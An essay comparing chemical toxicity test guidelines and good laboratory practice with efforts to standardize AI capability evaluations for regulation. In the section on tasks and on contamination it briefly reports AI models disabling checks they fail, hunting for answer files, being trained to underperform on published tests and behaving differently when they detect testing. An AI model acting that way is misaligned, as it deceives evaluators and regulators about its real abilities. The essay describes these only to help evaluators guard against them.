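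The chemicals' structure and use did not explain the disagreements, so the researchers suspect differences between animals and between procedures. The lethal dose can depend heavily on the rat's strain. For one dioxin, it is 10 to 18 micrograms per kilogram in Long Evans rats but more than 7,200 in Wistar Hannover rats. Sex and age can also change the result by a factor of about two. Some influences are hard to write into any guideline. For example, rats that handlers pick up by the tail are more prone to convulsions.

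### Other tests and other ways of counting

Repeatability looks better when a result can only be positive or negative. *Machine Learning of Toxicological Big Data Enables Read-Across Structure Activity Relationships (RASAR)*, by Luechtefeld, Marsh and colleagues (2018), compared repeated guideline studies in the EU's registration files, with 350 to more than 700 chemicals for each kind of test. A repeat gave the same answer 78% to 96% of the time, depending on the test.

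High overall agreement can be misleading when most chemicals are harmless. If 90% of all results are negative, two results picked at random from different chemicals will agree 82% of the time. The repeat rate for positive results is more informative, and Luechtefeld and colleagues found that it was only 50% to 87%. *Predicting toxicity of chemicals*, a summary of the same work, gives 69% for the six most common animal tests together. The researchers had an interest in the comparison because they were presenting software as an alternative to animal tests, and a company was already including it in a product.

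Eye irritation tests have a longer record of poor agreement. In the standard test, a laboratory puts a substance into a rabbit's eye and scores the damage. Weil and Scala organised a large comparison of eye and skin tests in 1971. Karmaus and colleagues, in their 2026 review, list results for nine substances and 24 laboratories, where the coefficient of variation between laboratories (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) was 42% to 59%. If the average score for a substance was 40 and the coefficient was 50%, about a third of the laboratories would typically report a score below 20 or above 60. Weil and Scala advised against making the procedures standard in new regulations, but the OECD adopted a version of the eye test ten years later.

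Results differ mostly in the middle of the scale. In one analysis of 491 substances in the 2026 review, a finding of serious eye damage repeated 73% of the time and a finding of no irritation 94% of the time, compared with 33% and 16% for the two middle categories. According to *New approach methodologies in human regulatory toxicology*, a second test of a mild or moderate irritant is more likely to leave it unclassified than to put it in the same category again. Skin tests on rabbits have a similar weakness. *Analysis of variability in the rabbit skin irritation assay* found that mild and moderate results each had less than a 50% chance of repeating, and that agreement improved when the researchers used only two categories.

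Results of tests for genetic damage also vary between studies of the same compound. Raitano, Pronk and colleagues (2026), in *Variability and uncertainty of data from genotoxicity test guidelines*, used a database of pesticide studies that European officials had judged acceptable. Among compounds with at least three studies, they counted those for which 85% or fewer of the studies agreed. For the Ames test, which looks for mutations in bacteria, this was 22% of 78 compounds. For a test for chromosome damage in rodent bone marrow, it was 77%, but of only 13 compounds. The standard was strict, because compounds typically had three to five studies, so a single differing result was enough to bring agreement below 85%.

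Which study a result came from explained the conflicting results for only about 30% to 40% of the compounds. Raitano and colleagues therefore think most of the variation comes from choices the guidelines allow, such as the species, strain and sex of the animals. Swiss-strain mice, for instance, gave positive results more often than other strains, but only six compounds in each of the two tests allowed this comparison.

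The rule for interpreting the data can also affect the result. The same review compared three databases of overall verdicts on whether chemicals damage chromosomes in living animals. For chemicals that any two databases shared, the verdicts matched only 43% to 75% of the time. One reason was that a single positive group of animals was enough for a positive verdict in one database, while verdicts in another were based on a case-by-case review of the evidence. The databases also differed on whether a negative result counts if nobody has shown that the chemical reached the bone marrow. A guideline that fixes the experiment but not its interpretation would leave this disagreement in place.

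### Why regulators accept the disagreement

Regulators had good reason to expect some of this variation from the start. Researchers had compared laboratories' results on acute oral toxicity since the 1960s, and Weil and Scala's work on eyes and skin was ten years old when the OECD adopted its first guidelines. Governments went ahead without waiting for tests that always gave the same results. Otherwise, each country would have used its own method, which would have added differences between methods to the differences between animals.

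The size and direction of the errors also matter. A system that sometimes confuses "Toxic if swallowed" with "Harmful if swallowed" is still useful if it rarely confuses either with a harmless substance. Guideline writers can choose which kind of error they prefer. The up-and-down procedure includes a quick check for substances that seem to have low toxicity, using a dose of 2,000 milligrams. According to ICCVAM's copy, the designers deliberately biased this check so that borderline substances tend to fail it, "to err on the side of safety".

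Because repeat tests can give different results, a company whose product lands in category 3 could pay for another test and have a fair chance of a milder label. A fixed method alone does not prevent this. The EU makes it harder by requiring companies to submit all the relevant information they hold, so the company would have to report both results.

The chemical record suggests that perfect agreement between laboratories is too high a standard for AI evaluations. It would be more reasonable to ask that someone has measured the disagreement, that it is small compared with the differences that matter, and that the legal categories are no finer than the test can reliably distinguish. For example, five levels of danger would be hard to defend if two competent evaluators could agree only on the highest and the lowest.

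### When the standard test is the wrong test

An official method can remain in use long after better ones are possible. According to Karmaus and colleagues' 2026 review, most of the OECD's animal tests never went through formal validation. The OECD adopted them largely because laboratories already used them. Newer methods have to meet a standard that many of the old ones never did, and developers often have to show that a new method's results match those of the old test.

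This can make a better test look worse than it is. Suppose the old test gives the right answer for 80 chemicals out of 100, and a new test gives the right answer for all 100. If officials treat the old results as the truth, the new test will seem wrong about 20. Raitano and colleagues make a similar point about genetic damage, arguing that agreement above 85% between two methods is probably due to limited or selected data.

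Stricter rules could also make results more consistent without making them more useful. If every laboratory used the same strain of mouse, their results would probably agree more often. But scientists may not know which strain responds most like humans, and a poor choice would produce the same wrong answer in every laboratory. For this reason, Raitano and colleagues suggest accepting some uncertainty instead of trying to remove it all.

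Skin allergy testing shows how regulators can move away from an old standard. For years, the usual test measured cell growth in the lymph nodes of mice. Scientists have since identified several steps by which a chemical causes an allergy. The chemical binds to proteins in the skin, activates the main cells of the skin's outer layer, and activates dendritic cells, which alert the immune system. Laboratories can now test for each step without live animals.

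None of these tests is enough alone, so toxicologists combine them by a fixed rule, called a defined approach. Kleinstreuer (2020), a toxicologist at a US government centre for alternative methods, describes one that starts by testing two different steps. If the two results agree, that result is final. If not, the laboratory tests the remaining step and the majority decides. If each test were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The errors are probably not independent, though, because a chemical that barely dissolves, for example, could cause problems in all three tests.

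EPA accepted this approach after a comparison with results from mice. Kleinstreuer describes the reproducibility of the animal data as the threshold for judging new methods, which means a new method should not have to match the mouse test better than repeated mouse tests match each other. In 2021 the OECD adopted guideline 497, its first on defined approaches for skin allergy. Under mutual acceptance of data, governments now have to accept results from these approaches as they accept results from animal tests.

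The objection about outdated standards is still partly valid. Eleven years passed between the KeratinoSens ring trial and guideline 497, even though skin allergy is one of the easier hazards to study outside an animal. Work on a guideline also continues after adoption. The page for the OECD's *Test No. 423* (2002) lists documents dated 2 July 2026 on tests of all three steps. But the OECD says that non-animal methods can so far replace animal tests only for hazards at the point of contact, such as skin and eye irritation and skin allergy. Laboratories still usually give a new powder to rats to find out whether swallowing it is deadly.

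## Whether an AI capability evaluation can be written as a test guideline

A capability evaluation already has most of the parts that make the rat test usable in law. Suppose a regulator wants to measure how well AI models can hack, and expands the earlier set of 50 flawed programs to 200. The model gets one hour and the same tools for each program. It scores a point if it finds a string of characters that the evaluators hid where only a successful attack can reach it. The evaluators run the set five times, and a developer whose model averages 70% or more must add safeguards before release.

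That description contains a task, a scoring rule, a number of repeats and a legal boundary, and parts of it are more exact than guideline 423. For example, a computer can check the string, whereas guideline 423 relies on laboratory staff to judge whether a rat is in severe distress. Evaluators can rerun the test on identical copies of the model as often as their budget allows. But the description doesn't specify who writes the model's instructions, how hard they try to get a good result, or what happens after developers have seen the 200 programs.

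### What governments and researchers have written down

Most official documents so far advise evaluators on how to choose and run a test. In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published AI 800-2, a draft on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March.

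International guidance published in July still cited that first draft. Government institutes from nine countries and the EU wrote this guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. It tells outside evaluators to define what they want to measure, justify their choice of benchmark, record their settings and report their uncertainty. It mainly covers automatically graded capability tests and leaves out studies of human users, propensity evaluations and the interpretation of results, which is where a regulator deciding whether to allow a release would most need help.

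Developers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. As the Network notes, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate three qualities. Internal validity means the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test, external validity means the result holds under real conditions, and reproducibility means someone else can get the same result. These requirements resemble the OECD's advice on validation, which describes what a good chemical test must show but is not itself a test.

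Researchers have also looked for common ground through a project called Evals-Consensus. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in several rounds, seeing the group's earlier answers between them. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter, describes a preregistered plan and participants from government, universities and industry. By June the project had published guidance on how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations, according to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026).

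| Document | Status | What it gives evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, January 2026 | Advice on choosing, running and reporting benchmarks |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Published February 2026 | A statistical method for analysing scores |
| EU Code, Appendix 3 | Published 2025 | Qualities that an evaluation must have |
| Evals-Consensus guidance | Published 2026 | Recommended practices for all stages |
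| The Network's guidance | Published July 2026 | Advice on running automated tests |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Draft, August 2026 | Steps for designing a customized assessment |

Only AI 800-3 is mainly a method, and it applies after the test is over. AI 200-2 takes the opposite approach to a test guideline. According to NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), AI has so many uses that organizations need measurements customized to their own goals. That may be good advice for a hospital buying software, but two hospitals that follow it could get results that nobody can compare.

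### Tasks and scoring rules

Hacking is relatively easy to write a test guideline for because success leaves evidence that a computer can check. Computers can also check much office work. Agents' Last Exam, described in the June digest, has 1,490 tasks from experts in 55 fields, and code scores them without human graders.

But a model can score a point for a correct answer without showing the ability being tested. The Network warns that models sometimes search for a benchmark's answers online, disable checks that they fail or find a solution file left in the test environment. Evaluators can switch off internet access, isolate the test environment and search the records for cheating. A guideline would have to specify these precautions as carefully as guideline 423 specifies when to stop feeding the rats before dosing.

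Many other abilities can't be scored by checking for a string. If a model advises someone on a failed laboratory procedure, a person has to judge the advice. Human graders are slow and expensive, so evaluators often ask another language model to grade the answers against a written list of criteria. The Network recommends comparing a sample of these grades with human judgments. It also warns that automatic grading may lead evaluators to test abilities that are easy for a machine to score, even when those are poor substitutes for the ability they care about.

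The choice of grader can favour some models. A test of whether models behave like clingy romantic partners used one of Anthropic's Claude models to identify all violations, and Claude models came first in four of the nine categories. The June digest points out this coincidence, which doesn't prove bias because Claude models may behave better in those categories. A guideline could reduce the doubt by requiring graders from at least two developers.

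### What a score of 60% means

Suppose the model exploits 120 of the 200 flaws, or 60%. If the programs are a random sample of all similar programs, the standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 200, or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the model's success rate on similar programs is probably between 53% and 67%.

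*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all questions of the same kind. If a model gave the same answers on every run, its benchmark accuracy would be 60% with no uncertainty, but its generalized accuracy would still have a margin of error of 7 points. Regulators should usually care about generalized accuracy, since attackers won't limit themselves to the 200 programs in the test.

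Keller and colleagues analysed results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). They used a statistical model that estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. In a simple version, log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty, where p is the chance of a correct answer. A model with an ability of 1 would answer a question of difficulty 0 correctly 73% of the time and a question of difficulty 2 correctly 27% of the time. The method needs more assumptions than a plain average, but if they hold, it often gives a narrower margin of error from the same data.

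Some pairs of models differed clearly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's summary *New Report*. A law that required safeguards for only the higher-scoring model in such a pair could be treating the two differently because of which questions the benchmark included.

Calculations like these usually treat the questions as independent, which may be wrong. The June digest reports that DeepMind researchers found 740 near-copies, including 212 exact copies, in MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. If the 200 programs were 100 pairs of near-copies, they would provide about as much information as 100 programs, and the margin would grow from 7 points to nearly 10.

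An average also hides how consistent a model is. One model might exploit only the same 120 of the 200 flaws on every run, while another has a 60% chance of exploiting each of the 200. Both average 60%. But if an attacker can try five times, the first model still exploits only 120 flaws, while the second exploits about 99% of them at least once (1 − 0.4⁵). The guideline therefore has to specify how many attempts count and whether one success in five is enough to count a flaw as exploited. In a test of danger it often should be, because an attacker can usually try again.

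Real models fall between these extremes. NIST gives the example of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models answered individual questions about data tables more consistently than those about logical fallacies. The Network adds that a model's answers can vary even when evaluators turn off the deliberate randomness in its word choice, partly because of how the provider's computers batch requests.

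Variation is a particular problem with agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Researchers at Princeton University evaluated 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs and repeated each task five times. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), they report that an agent frequently got different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. Agents often coped well with technical faults but failed when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks, and newer models may be more consistent.

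None of this rules out a guideline, since the rats used in chemical tests vary too. The Princeton researchers propose requiring several runs of each task rather than leaving them optional, which is an easy rule to write. They also found errors in the answer key of a customer service benchmark that had made agents look overconfident when they were right. Validation ought to catch such errors before a test has legal force.

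### One protocol or each model's best performance

The larger problem is elicitation, the work of bringing out what a model can do. Suppose a second team tests the same model on the same 200 programs, but rewrites the instructions and gives the model better tools and more time to reason. The score rises from 60% to 75%. The 15-point gain is about twice the sampling margin. Using 800 programs would cut the margin to 3.4 points but would not narrow the gap between the teams. Both teams are competent, but since the legal line is at 70%, only the second team's result would require the developer to add safeguards.

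Chemical regulators would normally respond by fixing the set-up, which for an agent is part of what the test measures, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out. But models respond differently to the same set-up, as these invented scores show:

| | Set-up A | Set-up B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 75% | 60% |
| Model 2 | 58% | 74% |

If the guideline required set-up A, model 2 would score well below the line, even though anyone who used set-up B could get 74% from it. The Network deals with this conflict by treating how answers are scored separately from how they are produced. Evaluators should always score in the same way. How strictly they standardize the instructions and settings should depend on whether they want to compare models under equal conditions or find out what each can do at its best. A test of danger needs to find out what a model can do at its best, because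 criminals will choose whatever set-up works.

A guideline could still standardize the search for a good set-up. It might allow each team 80 hours of staff time and a fixed computing budget, and list the tools and settings the team may change. Guideline 423 does something similar on a small scale by letting laboratories choose the starting dose but requiring them to report the reason. In its guidance, the Network already asks evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. It also lets them use a language model to improve the instructions. If every team had to use the same program to improve them, the search would be easier to repeat, although the program would soon be out of date.

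The search needs its own test items, because a team that tries 50 versions of the instructions and reports the best score on the same programs will partly be reporting luck. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. With 200 programs, that leaves about 50 for the final score, so a result of 60% would have a margin of error of nearly 14 points. To get back to 7 points, the evaluators would need about 800 programs in total. Better elicitation therefore makes the test more expensive, which is easy to overlook.

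The search also has no natural end. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, observes that some models keep improving as they use more computing on a task, even far beyond the most they used per task in training, so a model's best performance depends on the budget. Evaluators could treat computing as toxicologists treat dose, and report the share of flaws that the model exploits for $10, $100 and $1,000 of computing per program. The regulator would choose a top level that realistic attackers could afford, much as guideline 423 stops at 2,000 milligrams.

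Whoever pays for the test may not want the model to perform its best. A developer that runs its own test for dangerous capabilities has a reason to stop looking for ways to raise the score while it is still at 65%. Specifying a minimum effort would help, but a regulator would also need a way to check that the team made that effort.

### The joint exercises as ring trials

A ring trial would show how much results differ between competent teams. The closest equivalents in AI are three joint testing exercises by the Network, which until late 2025 was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The US, UK and Singapore institutes ran a pilot in November 2024, and larger groups ran exercises in February and July 2025. The United States did not take part in the third, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which found no later published exercise by the Network.

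The second exercise had two parts. In the first, the institutes translated questions about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards into ten languages, including English, and put them to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. In the second, the UK institute tested how well Mistral Large could hack, using the 40 tasks in Cybench. It ran each task ten times in English and ten times in Korean, with a limit of 100 messages per attempt, which gave 800 samples. Another 130,000 samples came from running 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark ten times each. These settings come closer to a test guideline than most of the guidance documents do, because another institute could copy them exactly.

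The main results in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) concerned the evaluation method. Human reviewers disagreed with the automatic grader in several languages, especially ones with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Even within a single language and with detailed instructions, reviewers found room for different interpretations. The institutes saved time by using the same software and style of instructions from the start, which they had not agreed on before the pilot.

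The third exercise tested agents. The UK led one part, on hacking, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that three members ran those tests. Singapore led the other part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. That part used 158 tasks, mostly from existing benchmarks, and tested how agents behave more than what they can do. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two models acting as agents, two others grading them, and human reviewers working in each language.

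Preparing the tasks revealed problems much like those in chemical ring trials. In some benchmarks, a language model generated the responses of the agent's tools, such as the contents of an inbox, so the responses could change between runs. The organizers replaced them with fixed responses written by hand. They also had to agree on which parts of the tools' code to translate, which a team working alone in English would have had no reason to consider.

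The exercise measured disagreement as the share of tasks on which a human and an automatic grader gave different pass-or-fail verdicts. This rate was probably lower than it would be between independent graders, because the human reviewers could see the automatic grader's verdicts and the calculation left out cases that humans could not assess.

The scoring rules also mixed capability with safety, so a less capable agent could look less safe. An agent that failed at an unclear but harmless request because it couldn't operate its tools got the same verdict as an agent that leaked a password. The Network's later guidance advises evaluators to measure such components separately.

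The exercises had a more basic limitation as ring trials, because in the language tests Singapore ran the models and each of the other institutes mainly reviewed answers in its own language. If the results in French and Telugu differed, the cause could be the model, the translation or the reviewers. The exercises came closest to a ring trial in February 2025, when Australia repeated the Mandarin Chinese tests and Japan repeated the Japanese ones on their own computers. The published summary gives no figure for how much their results differed from Singapore's.

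A proper ring trial would send several institutes the same models under code names. Each institute would follow the written procedure and do its own elicitation. Suppose five institutes scored one model at 58%, 60%, 66%, 71% and 75%. The mean would be 66% and the coefficient of variation about 11%, far below the 42% to 59% in the old comparison of rabbit eye tests. But two institutes would place the model above the 70% line and three below it. Regulators would learn that they need a wider margin around the line, or a rule for combining results from several institutes.

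Members have continued to cooperate on a smaller scale. The Singapore and Korean institutes jointly tested whether agents leak data during ordinary office tasks, as described in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). The Network also plans further guidance focused on agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

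### Tests that models can learn or outgrow

Publishing an AI test can make it useless, while publishing guideline 423 does not change how poisonous a chemical is. Developers train models on large amounts of internet text, which may include the test's questions and answers. A model can then score well by remembering the answers, a problem that evaluators call contamination.

In a danger test, contamination of this kind makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which a cautious regulator might accept. Deliberate gaming is more worrying, because a developer that wanted a low score could train its model to fail on the 200 published programs while leaving its hacking ability intact. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

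Keeping the items private helps with both contamination and gaming, and the Network recommends it for contamination. The essay *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that developers give their internal tests to outside organizations, which could run them on many companies' models and publish only the results. But outsiders can't check private items as easily, so an error in the answer key could go unnoticed for years. The items may also stop being private once evaluators send them to a model running on its developer's computers, unless a contract or technical safeguard prevents the developer from keeping them. A regulator could publish items after retiring them, as examination boards do with past papers.

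AI tests also become less useful as models improve. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. Cybench was hard enough to be useful in the February 2025 exercise, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview later solved all of it, according to Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI Capabilities*. If a hacking test took five years to get from ring trial to adoption, as KeratinoSens did, it could be obsolete before any government had to accept its results.

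Saturation matters less for a legal threshold than for a ranking. If a model scores 100%, the regulator still knows it is above the 70% threshold, just as a powder that kills every rat at the lowest dose clearly belongs in the most toxic category. But once every new model is above the threshold, regulators can no longer use the test to determine which ones need stronger precautions.

A guideline could avoid much of this by fixing the procedure and replacing the test programs every six months. It would specify how to choose the programs, hide the strings, run the model and score it. Each new set of 200 programs must be as difficult as the last, or a score of 70% would no longer mean the same thing, a problem that chemical tests avoid by measuring doses in fixed units such as milligrams.

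Experts cannot reliably estimate the questions' difficulty just by reading them. NIST reports that on GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty assigned by the question writers was only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. Evaluators would have to calibrate each new set by running it on models with known scores on the old set. If a reference model scored 60% on the old programs and 50% on the new ones, the new set would probably be harder, and the regulator would have to lower the threshold or add easier programs. Several reference models would be better than one, since a single model might have an unusual weakness.

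The same models could serve as positive controls, which are samples that laboratories include because they are known to have the effect being tested for. If a reference model that normally scores 60% scores 20%, something is probably wrong with the set-up. The Network recommends a similar check against developers' published scores, because faulty software or a provider's settings can weaken a model without any obvious sign. Reference models should preferably have public weights, so that laboratories can keep exact copies after the developer stops offering them.

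### From a score to a harm

A model that exploits 150 of the 200 software flaws in a test may still be unable to shut down a power company. An attacker also has to choose a target, get into its network, avoid detection and understand the equipment. The test covers only part of such an attack, and it may cover that part badly if its programs are simpler than real ones. A test has construct validity if it measures what evaluators say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language-model benchmarks, recommends that designers define the ability, measure only that ability and justify the connection between the ability and the measurement.

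Toxicologists also have to infer effects in people from effects in rats. But rats and people share much of their biology, and toxicologists can compare animal results with doctors' records of human poisonings. AI evaluators have far fewer real cases to compare with their scores. This is a problem in biology, where a working group at NTI, a US organization that works on nuclear and biological threats, is examining whether published evaluations measure the abilities that matter (NTI, 2026). It distinguishes between AI that helps people with less expertise and AI that extends what experts can already do. The same score could be alarming for one of these groups of users and unimportant for the other.

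One way to interpret a score is to ask experts how much it increases the chance of harm, but their answers can vary widely. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which examined whether language models can replace experts in making such estimates for hacking, found that two panels of human experts differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. That is more than the 15-point effect of elicitation in the example, so two regulators could reach different conclusions about the harm even if the test were perfectly repeatable.

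Studies with human participants remove some of the guesswork of inferring a capability from a proxy, such as inferring persuasiveness from a quiz about rhetoric. According to the June digest, the UK AI Security Institute compared AI systems with professional fundraisers in persuading people to donate real money to a charity, and the AI systems were up to three times as persuasive.

A human-uplift study tests whether people do better with a model than with ordinary resources such as an internet search. Suppose evaluators randomly divide 200 volunteers into two equal groups and give them a safe substitute for a dangerous task. Of the 100 volunteers without AI, 20 succeed, compared with 35 of the 100 with AI. The gain is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 27. The evaluators can be fairly confident that the model helps, but they can't tell whether it helps a little or a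 lot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out standards for such trials, so a written protocol could specify their design too.

These studies are too slow and expensive to repeat for every model update. The volunteers may also be less skilled or less determined than real attackers, and the safe substitute may leave out the hardest step. A regulator could run these studies occasionally to check whether a cheaper automated test predicts what people can do with a model, and rely on the automated test in between.

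The defined approaches for skin allergy combine the results of several partial tests. Evaluators could do the same for AI by testing separately whether a model can find a security flaw, exploit it and move through a network undetected. But toxicologists could check their rule for combining results against decades of data from mice. No comparable record exists for large AI-assisted attacks, so even if a written test measured a narrow ability quite well, officials would have little evidence for setting the legal threshold at 70% instead of 50% or 90%.

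## Good laboratory practice and independent checks on AI evaluators

A test guideline is of little use if the laboratory's report is false. In the 1970s, chemical regulators discovered that laboratories had made up some of the data behind products already on sale. They responded with good laboratory practice (GLP), the quality system that now accompanies the test guidelines.

### Invented data at Industrial Bio-Test

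Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, was once the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies and between 35% and 40% of all tests done in the country's private laboratories, according to *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023), a history that draws on internal company documents. IBT's largest customer was the chemical company Monsanto, which in 1969 ordered two-year animal studies of its PCBs, industrial chemicals that OECD countries agreed to restrict in 1973.

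Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist at IBT, later described the conditions. Loose rats chewed the feet of the caged ones. Dead rats decomposed until their tissue was useless to a pathologist, and staff replaced dead animals with live ones without saying so. Nobody had weighed the rats at some of the planned times, and Smith testified that Paul Wright, who ran the toxicology laboratory, made up the missing weights and gave them to him for the report.

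Monsanto also influenced the wording. In 1975 IBT sent the company a draft that called one PCB product "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and IBT made the change. Rosner and Markowitz have been expert witnesses in lawsuits against Monsanto, so they are not neutral, but they quote the correspondence directly.

The fraud came to light because an investigator compared IBT's reports with the records behind them. In 1976 Adrian Gross of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept finding the abbreviation "TBD/TDA" in the raw data of a drug study, where it marked animals whose bodies were too badly decomposed to examine. FDA later audited 867 IBT studies and invalidated 618 (71%). In October 1983 a court in Chicago found Wright and two other former IBT officials guilty of mail fraud and false statements to the government. That case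 concerned pesticides and drugs, not the PCB studies. EPA (1983) acknowledged in a press release that it had registered some pesticides on the basis of IBT's data, and that many of these products then needed lengthy retesting.

The problems went beyond outright fraud. When FDA inspected a small number of laboratories in 1975, it found careless experiments, badly trained staff, omitted data and companies that had not checked the results they submitted, according to *Regulation of animal care and research*, an article on the resulting rules. Congress gave the agency 600 new posts and $16 million. TDR/WHO's *Handbook Good Laboratory Practice (GLP)* (2001), a training manual from a tropical disease programme, lists further abuses from the period. Some laboratories took blood results for their untreated animals from unrelated studies, or altered the raw data to match the tables in the final report.

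FDA proposed GLP rules in 1976, and they took effect in June 1979. EPA issued its own in 1983. In 1978, the OECD set up an expert group, led by the United States, that used FDA's text as its starting point. Governments needed to trust each other's laboratories before they could promise to accept each other's data, so the OECD adopted the GLP principles in the same 1981 decision that required governments to accept the data. A second group, led by Germany, revised the principles, and the OECD adopted the new version in 1997.

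### What a laboratory has to do

Suppose a laboratory runs the 28-day study of the white powder under the OECD principles. One named person, the study director, controls the study and is responsible for the final report. Before the work starts, the director signs a study plan that identifies the powder and sets out the animals, doses, measurements, statistical methods and records to keep. A fixed plan makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis after seeing the results.

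On day 19, rat 27 dies because a faulty valve has cut off its water. At IBT, someone might have put a new rat in the cage. Under the principles of good laboratory practice, the technician must record the death promptly, then sign or initial the entry and date it. The entry is part of the raw data, the original records of what staff observed and did. Anyone who corrects it later must leave the old entry readable and give a reason, and a computer system must keep the same record of changes.

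The valve failure is a deviation, an unintended departure from the plan. The study director has to describe it and assess how it affects the study. A deliberate change to the plan, such as adding a blood test in week three, is an amendment, which needs a justification and a dated signature. The principles allow both, provided that a later reader can find a record of them.

The laboratory must also have quality assurance staff who take no part in the study they check. They inspect the work, compare the final report with the raw data and sign a statement giving the dates of their inspections. But they report to the laboratory's own management, so they are not independent of the business.

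When the study ends, the plan, raw data, samples and report go into an archive that only authorised staff may enter. If the laboratory closes and has no successor, the archive passes to the company that ordered the study. The laboratory also keeps a master schedule to track all the studies at the site.

The rules described so far rely on the laboratory to check itself. An OECD act of 1989 added a government check by requiring each country to monitor its laboratories through inspections and study audits. In a study audit, an inspector chooses a study and traces the figures in the report back to the original entries. *Good Laboratory Practice* (1998), from the Canadian Pest Management Regulatory Agency, explains that the act also limited the duty to accept data to countries that set up such a programme. Canada's inspectors typically visited every two years, and the laboratories paid a fee.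 A company that submitted a false statement of compliance could lose its registration.

In the United States, FDA inspects laboratories that study health effects, under a 1978 agreement that EPA (2014) describes. EPA mainly inspects environmental laboratories, but it audits data from both health and environmental studies. FDA's penalties range from rejecting a study to disqualifying the laboratory, according to LIMSWiki's *Good laboratory practice*.

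### Good records of an insensitive experiment

Good laboratory practice (GLP) gives a regulator reason to believe that a report matches what happened in the laboratory, but not that the experiment could have detected the harm or that the laboratory asked the right question. According to the Pest Management Regulatory Agency, Canada's monitoring authority does not assess a study's design, objectives or interpretation, which are the regulator's responsibility. TDR/WHO adds that planning and careful recording still remove many sources of error.

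Suppose the laboratory had tested the powder on a strain of rat with an unusually resistant liver. Even if the director signed every page and an inspector traced every number, an accurate finding of no liver damage in those rats might be badly misleading about people.

Scientists long argued about this limit in the case of bisphenol A (BPA), an ingredient of some plastics and can linings that can mimic the hormone oestrogen. The FDA and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had given special weight to two industry-funded GLP studies that found no harm at low doses. In *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008) argued that the agencies had mistaken good record-keeping for good science. They wanted regulators to rely on the most sensitive methods and on findings that independent teams had repeated, neither of which GLP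 requires. Another critical commentary, *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies to Assess Human Exposure*, counts nearly 1,000 BPA studies that the two agencies did not use because the studies failed the GLP criterion.

One of the critics' complaints was that the mice in one of the industry-funded studies responded only to a large dose of oestrogen, which can serve as a positive control for BPA. If so, their lack of response to a small dose of BPA means little.

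Becker and colleagues, who worked for industry associations, defended GLP in a letter to the same journal. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) replied in *Good Laboratory Practices* that they objected to using GLP to decide which studies count, but not to its original purpose of making fraud less likely by setting record-keeping standards for contract laboratories.

Tyl, who had directed the criticised studies, gave a fuller defence in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009). Guideline studies generally use large groups of animals, several doses and validated endpoints. The route of exposure also matters, because the body inactivates most swallowed BPA, while injected BPA bypasses much of that process. In Tyl's view, exploratory studies are good for identifying possible new effects, but regulators need stronger evidence before they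 base a limit on one.

Vom Saal and Myers (2010), in *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, answered that Tyl's data on prostate weight were flawed. They also reported that no industry-funded study had found effects at low doses, while more than 200 government-funded animal studies had. That contrast is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't establish the cause, because the two groups of studies also differed in their methods, and university researchers find it easier to publish an effect than the absence of one.

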